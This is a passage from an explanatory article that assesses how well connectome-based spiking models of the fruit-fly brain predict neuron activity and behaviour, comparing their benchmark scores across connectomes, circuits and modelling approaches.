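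The DNb08 result is impressive because the prediction came before the experiment, but the study can't provide an accuracy rate. Measuring one would require activating a broad sample of descending neurons in flies, including many that scored zero in the model, as Shiu and colleagues did with neurons in the feeding region.

### The brain model's rules in other places

Studies that reused the same simple neurons in other models offer a fairer comparison for the 95%. Minnick and colleagues applied every constant from the brain model to their connectome of another female fly's brain and nerve cord. They tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, setting the criteria for success before each test. To pass, a pathway also had to stop working when they shuffled the wiring.

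Seven passed, including sugar and bitter taste, escape from looming objects, and grooming with the front legs. Four failed outright, for instance because the signal never reached its target. The other four worked only partly or needed help, such as an electrical synapse added by hand.

The 47% score depends on how doubtful results are counted. Counting the four partial results as successes would raise it to 73%, though one of them was the opposite of what was expected. Two of the seven passes are also doubtful. Activating the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3 on one side increased the signals to the legs on that side, which met the criterion. But in the researchers' simulated body, stronger signals on one side turn the fly away from that side, while real flies turn toward it. Counting those two as failures would lower the score to 33%.

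The simulation did worse on smell. In a living fly, an odor activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode odors for learning. In the simulation, an odor activated 68% of them, and different odors activated mostly the same cells. After the network was stimulated, 67% of the cells kept firing even without an odor. The researchers brought the activity into a realistic range by cutting the output of one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength. A single weight for the whole brain may suit the feeding circuit it was set on but be far too strong elsewhere.

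They also added weak random input to every neuron, to imitate the resting activity that the brain model lacks. Escape and grooming still worked, but at 2 Hz of input the response to sugar dropped to 0.35 Hz and no longer passed the test. Sugar already had only a weak effect in this connectome, so the original brain model might do better. Testing Shiu and colleagues' feeding results with the same random input would show how many of them still hold.

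Even among models built from the FlyWire connectome, results depend on choices that a user might consider minor. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes a version with 139,248 neurons that drops connections of fewer than five synapses and reverses the sign of 44 neurons in the smell system. This version reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from the 2024 paper, or 62%. The difference shows that a score applies only to a particular version of a model. It doesn't show that the original results were wrong, because several things changed at once, including the version of the map.

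*Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) applies the same kind of spiking model to the visual system. It sends artificial spikes into neurons just behind the photoreceptors and examines which later neurons respond to lines at particular angles. The model covers much of the same system as that of Lappalainen and colleagues without any training. However, it treats every neuron as spiking, though many real neurons in this region don't spike.

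Muñoz Arias combined the approaches, using the brain model's spiking neurons for most of his simulated fly and the firing-rate model from Pugliese and colleagues for the rhythm of the legs. For escape, he added electrical contacts by hand. Each spike through a contact raised the receiving neuron's voltage by 10.5 millivolts, enough to make a resting neuron fire.

### The male connectome

On September 3, 2026, researchers at Janelia, Google and other institutions published the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain report more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Modelers can use the map to follow a signal from the eyes or the tongue to the motor neurons of the legs within one animal. With maps of both sexes, researchers can begin to see how much the wiring varies between individuals.

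Some of the models built on the map so far have little to do with how flies behave. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) turned the map into a network with one trainable weight for every connection and taught it to do sums such as 38 + 45. Training can change the strength of every connection, so the network could get every sum right and still not resemble a fly. *FPGAFly* (2026) is an engineering project that fits the map's 166,700 neurons onto one FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure. A faster simulation would make large screens easier to run but would not make the predictions more accurate.

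With more maps, researchers can also check whether a model's success depends on one particular map. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) found that two reconstructions of the heading circuit can differ about as much as two flies do, and that such differences break trained models of the circuit. If the same is true of other circuits, a trained model may need retraining for each new map. The brain model's rules can run on any map without retraining, but Minnick and colleagues' results show that its predictions may change.

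### Comparing the whole brain with recordings

None of these scores measures how well a model reproduces activity throughout the brain. Apparently nobody has published a test that compares the brain model's predictions with recordings of individual neurons across a living fly's whole brain. Such a test would be the closest match to Wright's claim about the firing of virtual neurons.

The closest work compares activity across whole brain regions. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* describes BrainTrace, a system that trained a spiking model with FlyWire's wiring on the activity of a resting fly's brain. BrainTrace modeled how active each region is and which regions tend to be active together. The brain model in Eon's simulated fly is silent at rest, so it would currently fail such a test.

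A simulated brain region's total activity may also match the real fly's even if the wrong half of its neurons fire. A convincing test would therefore need recordings from identified cell types, like those that Lappalainen and colleagues used, but from many parts of the brain. Researchers would also need to specify in advance whether the model must match the timing, size or only the direction of a response.

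### One parameter or hundreds

The brain model's main advantage is that, with one adjustable number, it can make predictions about almost any neuron in the brain, including neurons whose purpose nobody knows. Lappalainen and colleagues needed a task to train their model on, and they could choose motion detection because biologists already knew that the circuit does it. For much of the brain, the right task is hard to identify.

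In return, the trained model can predict things that the brain model can't, such as which direction of motion a neuron prefers and how long its response lasts. These depend on differences between neurons. When Lappalainen and colleagues sorted all their cells into only three types (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became about as poor as with random parameters. The brain model simplifies further by giving every neuron identical properties, which is probably enough to predict whether a signal reaches MN9 but not when it arrives.

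More parameters also give a model more ways to be wrong. Training finds settings that work, but they may differ from the fly's, as the T4c neurons show. A model with one parameter is less prone to this kind of error. When it makes a mistake, the cause must lie in the map or the assumptions, so Shiu and colleagues could look for it there, as they did with Usnea.

A model can also be built from behavior, without a connectome. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, switched off groups of visual neurons in courting male flies and trained a network on how their behavior changed. Connectome data later confirmed some of the network's predictions. Cowley told The Transmitter that the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it is to train it to match recorded behavior. A developer who wants a virtual fly to behave realistically may therefore have to give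 up some fidelity to the wiring, which would weaken any claim that the result is a copy of a brain.

If one puts the 95% beside the visual model's 94%, the two look equally good. With so few types tested, the difference means nothing anyway, since the 95% confidence interval for 30 correct out of 32 runs from about 80% to 98%. The larger difference is in how hard the questions were. In the activation screen, the brain model beat the simplest strategy, always answering "no", by only 8.5 percentage points. Guessing between light and dark gives about 50%, so the best visual network gained about 44 points. (The gain would be smaller if most of the 32 types prefer the same one, because always giving that answer would beat guessing.)

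The 95% is a good result for a model with almost no fitted parameters, and few other fly models have been tested on as many types of neuron in living animals. But a model with the same neurons and constants scored only 47% when it used a different fly's connectome and was tested on a wider range of behaviors.
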